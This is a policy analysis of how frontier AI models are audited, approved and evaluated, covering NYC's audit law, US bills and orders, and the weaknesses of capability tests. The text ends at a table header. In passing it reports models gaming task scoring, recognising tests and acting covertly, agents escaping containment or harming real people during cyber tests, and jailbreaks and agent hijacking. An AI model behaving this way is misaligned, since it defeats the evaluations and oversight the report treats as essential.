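New York City requires audits of AI software that helps employers choose staff. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, allows an employer to use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

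The audit centres on a ratio, which is the tool's selection rate for one group divided by its highest selection rate for any group. If a hiring tool built on M selected 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women would be 0.75. The city's law doesn't set a minimum, so an employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human decisions, and each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies. An outsider who finds no report therefore can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has decided that its tool isn't covered, or doesn't use such a tool.

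An audit published by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025 found that the city agency that enforces the law was missing violations. The agency had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The agency had relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. Few complaints are to be expected, because a rejected applicant has little way of knowing that software was involved.

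The city required independent auditors but let employers decide whether they needed one, and then barely checked. Frontier developers have even more freedom, because most of the arrangements described above are voluntary and developers negotiate their scope. A law for M would have to define who needs an audit using facts the developer can't reinterpret, such as the amount of computing used in training, and assign someone to look for companies that haven't had one.

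### Judgement, secrecy and the power to act

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, thinks much of the talk of auditing is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly verify, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. She fears that people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on experts' opaque judgement. METR's redacted assessment in November is a good example of what worries her.

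Her argument is strong against audits that end in a single verdict of "safe", but weaker against audits of facts. An auditor can establish today whether 3,000 attacks took place, whether any successes went unrecorded, which version of M the red team used and who approved the release. Whether 3,000 attacks are enough remains a judgement. An audit report should separate facts from judgements, so that a reader can accept the facts and dispute the conclusion.

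Deep access also creates risks. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators could leak ways to bypass a model's safeguards, or accidentally carry one company's methods to another. METR, for example, now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and, in May, tried to reach internal data through a system that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. These risks are a weak reason to refuse auditors access, because developers can control that access carefully. Temporary accounts, access logs and reading rooms on the developer's premises would reduce the risks, and other industries use them routinely.

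Gyges's remaining objection is that auditors lack authority. Anthropic can take back any power METR has over it, whereas the bank supervisors to whom Amodei compared embedded evaluators work for a regulator. Better pay arrangements and stricter conflict-of-interest rules wouldn't change this. If an auditor found that M's filters had stopped working, they could tell the developer and perhaps the public, but they couldn't order the developer to take M offline.

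## The case for government approval before release

Unlike an auditor, a public authority could order M offline or block its release. Supporters of government approval think the state should hold this power because a release can kill people who never used the model and had no say in the decision. Such people carry most of the risk, although M's developer collects the revenue. Voters can remove a government that decides badly, and companies can challenge its decisions in court.

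Approval would also help with the collective action problem that led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause, because an authority can hold back both M and a rival's model. But the authority's power ends at the border, so a foreign developer that publishes its model's weights could undo much of the benefit.

Governments also have intelligence agencies, so they are better placed than an AI company to judge how many people want to carry out a biological attack.

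The biggest practical difference is when the evidence is inconclusive, as it is for M. If the developer needs permission, M stays off the market until the evidence improves, whereas M goes on sale if the government has to justify stopping the release.

### What current advocates propose

In December 2026, Microsoft, which sells AI models and the computing power to run them, called for mandatory government testing. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) would require the tests before release for "frontier-defining" models, whose abilities may be new and whose risks are less well understood. Developers would still run their own tests, and qualified outsiders would also assess the models. Governments would set the safety standards and keep the final say over the most consequential decisions.

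Microsoft wants legislators to grant these powers before a crisis. A regulator would start by demanding information or further tests, and could then impose safeguards, monitoring or conditions on deployment. If that wasn't enough, it could restrict access to computing power or bring the technology under stronger public control. AI systems that do AI research would face tighter limits as they became more autonomous. This is a striking position for an AI company, although one of Microsoft's size can afford compliance more easily than a small competitor.

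In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked Senate leaders for binding government standards. They argued that when transparency is voluntary, companies decide how much to disclose. They also wanted mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before both internal and external deployment.

The most concrete machinery is in *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal from November that carries no author's name. It starts from the way the United States treats nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens, where the government defines the hazard and the protection each level of hazard requires. For AI, it would work as follows:

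1. The standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies write a common hazard scale. It covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and specifies safeguards for each level. They test it against real incidents and publish it within six months.
2. A team of federal examiners works inside each company that develops the most advanced models. The examiners have full access to facilities and models, and check safeguards while the models are being built. They deal only with national security, which excludes content moderation and business decisions.
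3. AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions goes through independent testing before deployment. Contractors must disclose known risks and serious incidents, and a company that knowingly conceals serious risks could face civil penalties.

Resident examiners at M's developer could have seen the novice trial while staff were still designing it and asked for trained biologists and more than 40 people in each group. A common scale would also stop two developers from giving identical models different ratings.

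But the proposal doesn't explicitly let examiners refuse a public release, and one of the precedents it cites, the supervision of large financial institutions, suggests that this matters. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, 31 of its supervisors' findings were still open, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems. Examiners who found M's filters inadequate could similarly document the problem but be unable to delay the launch.

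### What the American government did in 2026

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to submit their most advanced models for a security review before release. The White House had postponed a signing ceremony in May over fears that the order would hurt American competitiveness. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the final version cut the review window from 90 days to 30.

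The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the three agencies also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer that takes part gives the government early access to its model, and the government runs its own tests. The standard is secret, and because it concerns cyber abilities, it might never cover a model like M, whose main danger is biological.

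The order expressly disclaims any power to require licences or permits, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes. Ten days later, the Commerce Department nonetheless imposed a licence requirement by sending Anthropic an "is informed" letter covering its Mythos and Fable models. Such a letter tells a company that it needs an export licence for a particular item, without the department first issuing a public rule. Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models on 12 June and restored them on 1 July.

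*US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the department acted after researchers found ways around the models' safeguards, and that the United States had never before applied export controls directly to model weights. As far as is known, the evidence was a set of jailbreaks, but the standard used to judge them is less clear. OpenAI found new jailbreaks in Astra before releasing it, and a rule against any model with a known jailbreak would probably keep every frontier model off the market. Officials must have thought these jailbreaks were worse than usual, but they published no test that other developers could apply to their own models. Outsiders also cannot tell what Anthropic had to show to get its models back.

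OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to. Even less is publicly known about why the government asked. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the two episodes amount to licensing in practice. That seems right, since a request is harder to refuse when the government has just forced a competitor to withdraw its best products. Developers now face something like an approval system, but without the published criteria, deadlines and appeals that usually come with one.

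The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September, leaves the companies and their auditors, rather than the government, to gather and judge the safety evidence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

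### Two institutes that test but cannot refuse

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models before and after release. It has no statutory power to demand access to a model or block its release, and developers decide how much time the institute gets for testing.

Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, can't refuse a release either. It was the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and gave it a narrower focus on national security. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* notes that an early draft of the main House bill would have written the centre into law. Without a statute, a future secretary could close it or give it a different job.

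Both institutes can still help a company that wants it. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacks the AI itself could have taken control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A veto would have added nothing in that case, but it would matter if a company disagreed with the finding or planned to launch the next morning.

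### What the bills would change

The main bill in the House of Representatives is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would have the Commerce Department license private verifiers to assess the largest developers, meaning those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. It doesn't require government approval. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises the bill's design because it draws on the industry's specialists and keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute, where they would soon be obsolete.

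The government would step in only in an emergency. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final order lasts 90. The Secretary can renew a final order only by making a new finding. The developer can demand a hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

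No other federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This restriction on other officials might have prevented the export-control episode, or at least forced the government to put its reasons in writing.

The verifiers' standard is less demanding than it looks. Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), safeguards are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a catastrophe involving M would kill 10,000 people. The upper bound on M's risk, 0.002 a year, then comes to

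*0.002 × 10,000 = 20 expected deaths a year*

M would pass if a verifier believed its contribution to medical research would save 100 lives a year, even though the bound is twenty times a limit of 1 in 10,000. Verifiers would have to judge not only the developer's risk estimates but also its forecasts of benefit, which no red team can test.

The bill is stricter about marginal risk. It disregards information that the public can already get in similar form elsewhere, unless the only other source is another foundation model, a broad class that includes M and its rivals. M's developer therefore probably couldn't excuse M by pointing out that a competitor's model helps novices almost as much.

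Anthropic circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. The table compares both bills with the two proposals described earlier.

| Proposal | Who evaluates | Who can block a release | What somebody must prove |
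|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers with a federal licence | The Secretary of Commerce, for up to 90 days at a time | The Secretary must show an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who need no licence | The government, through a court | The government must show an imminent catastrophic risk |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Federal examiners inside the company | Nobody explicitly, except for defence AI | Safeguards must match the model's hazard level |
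| Microsoft's proposal | The developer, outside assessors and government testers | The government, under powers set in advance | Governments would set the standard |

Neither bill would be likely to stop M's release. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent risk as one that is "present or impending", and a red team's 3,000 failed attempts are weak evidence of that. Both bills put the burden of proof on the government, so uncertainty about M favours release. Verifiers could still press M's developer for better evidence, but an emergency order would require a much clearer danger.

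The Senate has considered a stronger power, which would let the government block unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that negotiators wanted to combine this power with a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal override of state AI laws. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles that include a federal role in testing, according to *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (Roll Call, 2026). Before this year's incidents, an earlier group of senators had proposed an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department.

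Bills that haven't passed when the new Congress convenes in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that the president, who prefers light regulation, could also veto any new bill. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees this as a chance for narrower rules that address the main concerns without slowing innovation.

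### Delay, secrecy and political use

The most immediate drawback of approval is delay. If a developer releases a new model every three months, a 90-day review takes up the whole interval. Delay can also reduce safety, because a model that finds software flaws can help people repair them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a brief "defender's window", in which defenders can use AI to fix weaknesses before attackers have the same abilities. A regulator could let vetted defenders use a model during its review, and resident examiners could do much of their work before training ends. The argument for hurrying is much weaker for M, whose danger is biological.

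A 30-day review is too short for a novice trial large enough to settle the doubts about M, so officials will mostly read the developer's own evidence.

The government has some reason to keep its cyber tests secret, since developers could train their models to pass published tests and attackers could learn from them which abilities to look for. But it could keep the questions secret and still publish the passing standard, its decisions and the main reasons for them. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the White House announced its evaluation framework in August without releasing it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on institutional faith instead of verifiable evidence. If the government didn't explain its verdict on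 M, the public would have to accept it on the same kind of faith.

Secrecy also makes political abuse harder to detect. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) recounts that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic had called for an industry slowdown, in the months before the export-control letter. The government was already in conflict with the company whose products it took off the market. Officials may have acted only because of the jailbreaks, but the government had published no standard against which anyone could check its motives.

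Government approval can extend well beyond safety, as it does in China. Since 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering many generative AI services to the public, and the rules require output to reflect "core socialist values". A narrow legal mandate, written reasons for decisions and quick access to a court would help prevent this elsewhere. The FRONTIER Act includes all three for its emergency orders, and an approval law could copy them.

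Governments can also be too lenient for political reasons. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* reports that the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 on bringing commercial AI into military and intelligence work. If the armed forces rely on M, other parts of the government may be reluctant to find it unsafe.

Government approval would also require people and methods to assess models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on an OpenAI blueprint, objects that the blueprint's main requirements rely on evaluation methods and certified assessors that don't yet exist and would take years to develop. The FRONTIER Act gives a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, 180 days to write rules on developers' frameworks, on licensing verifiers and on which changes to a model require a new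 assessment. Yet the bill does little to set up an office to carry this out, as the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* argues. These gaps are a good reason to fund government testers before giving them a veto, but a weaker reason to leave the decision with M's developer, who would also be unsure of M's risk without the missing methods.

### How the regulator came to depend on Boeing

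A regulator without enough expertise will rely on the expertise of the company it regulates. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new type of airliner, and it approved Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

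The FAA had long allowed Boeing employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf. There were sensible reasons for this, since the agency had too few engineers to check every part and Boeing's staff knew the aircraft best. People give the same reasons for relying on AI developers. But the House transportation committee's 2020 investigation, together with later court documents, showed how the arrangement left the FAA without facts it needed:

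- Boeing first designed MCAS to move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees, then raised this to 2.5. The FAA group that decided on pilot training didn't know about the wider use of MCAS when it agreed to leave the system out of its training report.
- Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within about four seconds. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing didn't tell the FAA.
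- In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of responding employees who did certification work for the FAA said they felt undue pressure.

The FAA was also slow to act on its own analysis. After the first crash, it estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal accidents over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the problem. The FAA sent pilots instructions and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came three months after the estimate.

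An AI regulator could go wrong in much the same way as the FAA's training group, which made its decision about an earlier version of MCAS. Suppose M's developer gives officials its red-team report, then connects M to laboratory software a week before launch. Officials who had read only the report would base their approval on tests of M without that software. The developer's own safety staff might notice, but telling the government could delay their employer's launch.

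The crashes are a poor argument for leaving approval to manufacturers, because Boeing withheld the information and would have had less to fear without a regulator. In 2020, Congress tightened the arrangement by requiring the FAA to approve the employees manufacturers choose for this work and penalising managers who interfere with them. The equivalent for M would be to have government testers attack the exact version due for release, and to require the developer's safety staff to report changes directly to those testers.

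## How much confidence current tests can give

Even government testers who attack the exact version of M due for release would have to interpret their results. All seven views rely on tests, but they need different things from them. A capability threshold needs a yes or no, and so does an official deciding whether to approve a release. A safety case or a risk report needs support for a claim, and its writer can make a more modest claim if the support is weak. A numerical limit needs a probability, which is the hardest to get. Assessors who certify or audit a developer mainly need enough detail to see how the developer got its result and whether someone else would get the same one.

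M's novice trial supports the claim that M gives novices at least a little help with planning, but it can't settle whether M reaches the 25-point threshold or yield the probability of an attack. Sampling error is part of the reason, but a test can also be precise but address the wrong question. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) uses three terms from measurement theory for the ways this happens. Construct validity is whether a test measures the intended ability, ecological validity is whether the setting resembles real use, and inference validity is whether the conclusion follows from the result. M's trial has a problem with construct validity, since planning a procedure is different from carrying it out. M's red-team test has a problem with ecological validity if criminals are more patient than paid testers. Concluding from 3,000 failed attacks that M is safe would be an error of inference.

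### Weak elicitation

Testers usually limit how many tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) a model may use on a task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tried much larger limits on up to 12 models and seven benchmarks, and let the models submit answers repeatedly.

The effect depended heavily on the benchmark. Moving from the usual limit to the larger one raised average scores by about 12 percentage points on both FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields. The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. On two software benchmarks and a medical one, the extra tokens added between 0.3 and 1.3 points. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at the 50-million-token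 limit, so their scores there are lower bounds on what they can do.

McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually benefit more from a large budget. A developer that keeps using the same small budget will therefore underestimate each new model by more than the last, and progress will look slower than it is. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's abilities is only a claim about a testing configuration unless it comes with a description of how testers elicited those abilities.

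Even a small gap can change a decision. If better prompts or tools had helped two more of M's 40 novices pass, the measured gain would have been exactly 25 points, and M would have reached the threshold.

A low success rate can also be more worrying than it looks. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends reporting the expected cost of each success. If a model completes an attack in 10% of attempts and each attempt costs $170, an attacker pays about $1,700 on average for a working attack.

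### Inflated scores

Scores can also be too high. METR first estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, at about 13 hours. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a person. According to OpenAI, reviewers then found that the model had earned some of its successes by exploiting flaws in the tasks or the scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

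Benchmarks also leak into training data, so a model may remember an answer instead of working it out. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of 500 programming problems. Every leading model it checked could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% had faulty tests that rejected correct answers. Memorization could therefore raise scores on this benchmark while faulty tests lower them, with no simple way to correct the scores.

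A benchmark is saturated when the best models score close to 100% on it. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, so its successor could not score higher and the test can no longer measure progress.

A developer that overestimates a model's abilities mostly wastes time and money. Overestimating the model's safeguards is more dangerous, and the same kinds of mistake can cause both errors. If M's red team reused attacks that the developer had already trained M to resist, the team's 3,000 failed attempts would be little evidence that M can resist new attacks.

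### Conditions unlike real use

In 2025, METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 programming tasks from open-source projects. Its code passed the automated tests on 38% of them, but when METR's staff reviewed the work as a project's maintainers would, none of it was ready to use without changes. A company that wanted to replace programmers would have overestimated the model if it had relied on the 38%. The gap would matter less to someone worried about cyberattacks, because an attacker doesn't need tidy code.

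*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) examines how the format of questions and the software around a model affect measured safety. It predicts that multiple-choice tests will misrepresent the risks from a model's knowledge of biological and chemical weapons. Ziosi and colleagues add that most tests examine one model alone, while real systems increasingly combine several. They also say that small changes in wording can alter the results considerably. M's developer could easily test a chatbot and then sell an agent with a web browser and a link to laboratory software.

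### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. A model's score is how often it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than that company's older ones.

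Asking models whether they are being tested measures whether they can recognize a test when prompted, not how often they think about it unprompted or whether they act on it. Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound on spontaneous recognition, assuming that the models answered honestly. Measurement is also difficult because how test-like a transcript of real use seemed to other models depended partly on which model had produced it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) suggests, based on eight experiments on 37 open models, that several separate abilities are involved, so a developer that reports low "test awareness" needs to say which one it measured.

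There is some direct evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a model acted covertly more often when researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and less often when they introduced the idea that it was being tested. This is worrying because a model can look safer in tests than it would be in use.

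In a later test, Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release, and the model still answered correctly. This result is reassuring but harder to interpret, because the model's good behaviour may have depended on suspecting a test. Its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs of this suspicion in 52% of samples, and in none of the comparison runs.

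This problem matters most for claims about what a model would choose to do. It matters less for M's novice trial, because people asked for help over a long period, much as real users would. M could still have held back if it guessed the trial's purpose.

### Few trials with people

Trials like M's are the best way to find out whether a model helps novices. Ziosi and colleagues report that trials with representative numbers of people are uncommon, partly because they are slow and expensive.

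In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran one of the largest trials of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. It randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone, on tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus. About 5% of the people with AI completed the core sequence, against about 7% of those without. Only nine people completed it, so this comparison provides almost no evidence either way. Pooling the individual tasks gave an estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have slightly reduced the success rate or more than doubled it.

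In Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, people with the model scored two and a half times as high as people without it, but the trial scored written plans, not laboratory work. The two trials used different models and different people, so the gap between their results is not a reliable measurement. The gap is still a reason to doubt that M's 20-point gain in planning would carry over to the laboratory. It offers less reassurance about newer models, because the models in the laboratory trial were already old when the results appeared in 2026.

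### How quickly an inability claim expires

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in AISI's tests. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average.

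AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier ranges had a weak path for models to find, but AISI planted none in this one. Each model started with access to the network but no login details, and had to gain control of the research systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported the results on 1 December. The details in the table come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

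| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". After twelve successes in twelve runs, the true success rate could still be as low as 78% at 95% confidence, but even that would be alarming at $168 a run.

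The network was easier to attack than AISI had intended. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a router setup error let a model disguise its connections as internal and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI had also turned off one group of Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation. The computers ran automated protection, but no person or AI defended the network, and a real security team might notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack. Real companies also have cloud services, staff and old equipment, which Zero Energy lacked. AISI ran the tests with the models' cyber safeguards off, so the results are closer to what a thief could do with a stolen copy than to what a customer could do.

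These limits weaken the claim that Astra could break into a well-run company, but they affect the comparison between models much less, because GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the same range and failed every time. OpenAI had rated both Astra models Critical for cybersecurity, and Constantin reports that AISI thinks its results support the rating.

Suppose a developer had argued, when Sol was the best available model, that its network defences were adequate because Sol could not get through Zero Energy. The evidence would have been excellent, but the argument would have failed as soon as Astra arrived. It might have been wrong even about Sol. AISI notes that better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could improve results, and it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. An inability claim should therefore name the model, the tools and the budget, and expire when any of them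 changes.

### What can raise confidence

The simplest remedy is a safety margin, and its size should depend on how wrong the test could be. Suppose M's developer repeats its novice trial with 460 people in each group, which reduces the sampling error to about 5 points. Suppose it also finds that better elicitation could add 12 points, as it did on two benchmarks for McFadyen and colleagues (biology may well differ). The developer should add the two figures, because weak elicitation pushes the result in only one direction:

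*25-point threshold − 5 points for sampling error − 12 points for elicitation = 8 points*

M would count as below the threshold only if its measured gain were 8 points or less. With the original 40 people in each group, the sampling error alone is about 17 points, so the margin would be 29 points and exceed the threshold itself.

The margin should also allow for improvement before the next test, but forecasts of that improvement have been poor. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Between tests six months apart, task length would grow by a factor of about 1.7 at the first rate and about 2.4 at the second. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then beat the February projection too. Forecasts are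 still worth making, because assuming no improvement would be even less accurate. Developers should use them as a reason to test sooner and leave a larger margin, but never as proof that a model will stay below a threshold.

Several independent lines of evidence give more confidence. Before AISI's results, OpenAI had Irregular's tests and its own expert-led trials of Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* shows that the success rate on its "Hard" challenges rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with Astra. AISI, OpenAI and Irregular all found a large jump in ability, although Astra still failed Irregular's hardest challenges.

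Extra tests add little if they share a weakness, as with separate arguments in a safety case. OpenAI gives outside testers advice on getting the most from its models and asks them to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding agent. This should prevent some very weak tests, but a flaw in the advice or in Codex could affect every tester. Most outside testers have also had only short, limited access, which makes them more likely to miss the same things. At least one group should design its own setup from scratch.

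When a capability test is inconclusive, a developer can shift its effort to the safeguards, because release depends on the residual risk. OpenAI did this in August, when it expanded testing of its safeguards and security controls for Astra. Safeguard tests need strong elicitation too. In its work on GPT-5.5, AISI's expert red team found a jailbreak that worked across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied, and built its own software to apply the jailbreak repeatedly. A developer that tries only simple prompts can claim only that its safeguards resist simple prompts. For M, three weeks of work by a few experts might be better evidence than the 3,000 attempts, despite the far lower count. Such work would count for almost nothing in the zero-failure calculation, so a reviewer should consider who the attackers were and what they had to work with, as well as how often they failed.

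Real use provides evidence that laboratory tests can't, because customers bring their own tools, goals and mistakes. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many safeguards for frontier models are recent and lack a sustained record outside tests. But building that record exposes people to the risks the safeguards are meant to reduce.

### Stopping a release, or releasing a little to learn

People who accept all of this still draw opposite conclusions. Some see the uncertainty as a reason to stop. Russell argues that developers should have to demonstrate safety before release. His position fits the evidence on elicitation well, because testers who miss an ability usually discover the mistake only after someone else has used it, which would be too late to prevent a biological attack.

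Others reply that waiting may never settle the matter. Laboratory trials end after the models they tested are obsolete, and a benchmark that took five months to build can be saturated on first use. A small, closely monitored release would produce evidence about real users while letting defenders use the model. Holding a model back also carries risk, since people outside the developer can face some danger from a model that is still being tested. According to Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026), agents from Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have also broken out of containment.

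OpenAI delayed Astra and then widened access in stages. This combination makes more sense for a model that finds software flaws than for M.

The argument for a limited release depends on whether it can answer the open question. Suppose M's developer offers it to fifty vetted laboratories and expects 200 malicious attempts a year. Six months without a success would mean about 100 failed attempts, which is only enough to rule out a success rate above about 3%. The red team has already ruled out anything above 0.1%, if its attacks were realistic. The developer would therefore learn very little from the release about how well M's safeguards hold against criminals. It could learn much more about elicitation, because trained biologists would spend months trying to get useful work out of M, and the novice trial included no trained biologists.

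A score that keeps rising at the largest budget anyone has tried, as in the hacking exercises, would favour stopping, because the testers then don't know how capable the model is. So would a new red team finding new ways through soon after the previous team failed. A limited release looks better when scores have levelled off under strong elicitation, different teams agree, and the developer could detect a mistake and withdraw access before serious harm. The last condition rules out publishing the weights, because nobody can withdraw them once they are released.

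A developer could also check its tests by publishing predictions before it offers M to the fifty laboratories. It could predict what their biologists will manage to do with M and how many jailbreaks will turn up. If such predictions held for several models in a row, regulators would have a reason to trust the developer's predictions for the next model. If the laboratories got much further with M than predicted, the developer would learn that its tests were too weak to support a public release.

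## Whether one decision before release is enough

Test results describe a model on the day of the test, with the tools and users it had then. The developer still has to decide how early to test the model and how long to rely on the results.

Developers have good reasons to decide once, just before public release. Criminals can't misuse M until they have access to it, so almost all the danger from novices begins on launch day. By then the developer has finished M and its filters, and testers can attack the version that customers will use. An earlier test might cover a version that the developer later discards. Release is also a public event with a date, so it is easy to write into rules. California's law and the EU's code both tie their reports on new models to release.

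But some dangers don't depend on release. A thief can copy M's weights as soon as they exist. A model with tools can take unauthorised actions during training, and a model that speeds up AI research does much of that work inside the company. Even a safety test can do harm. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that agents in one of the institute's own cyber tests took sustained action against real people, beyond the limits of their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened internet access, set up real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests.

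An early version of M doesn't need a large novice trial until outsiders are about to get access. While only a few researchers can use M, its developer mostly needs to know whether M could escape and whether someone could break in and steal it.

### Checks before staff use

The reviews OpenAI described in November work roughly this way. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes what the company relies on at each stage. In the table, "alignment" means training the model to behave as its developers intend.

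| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
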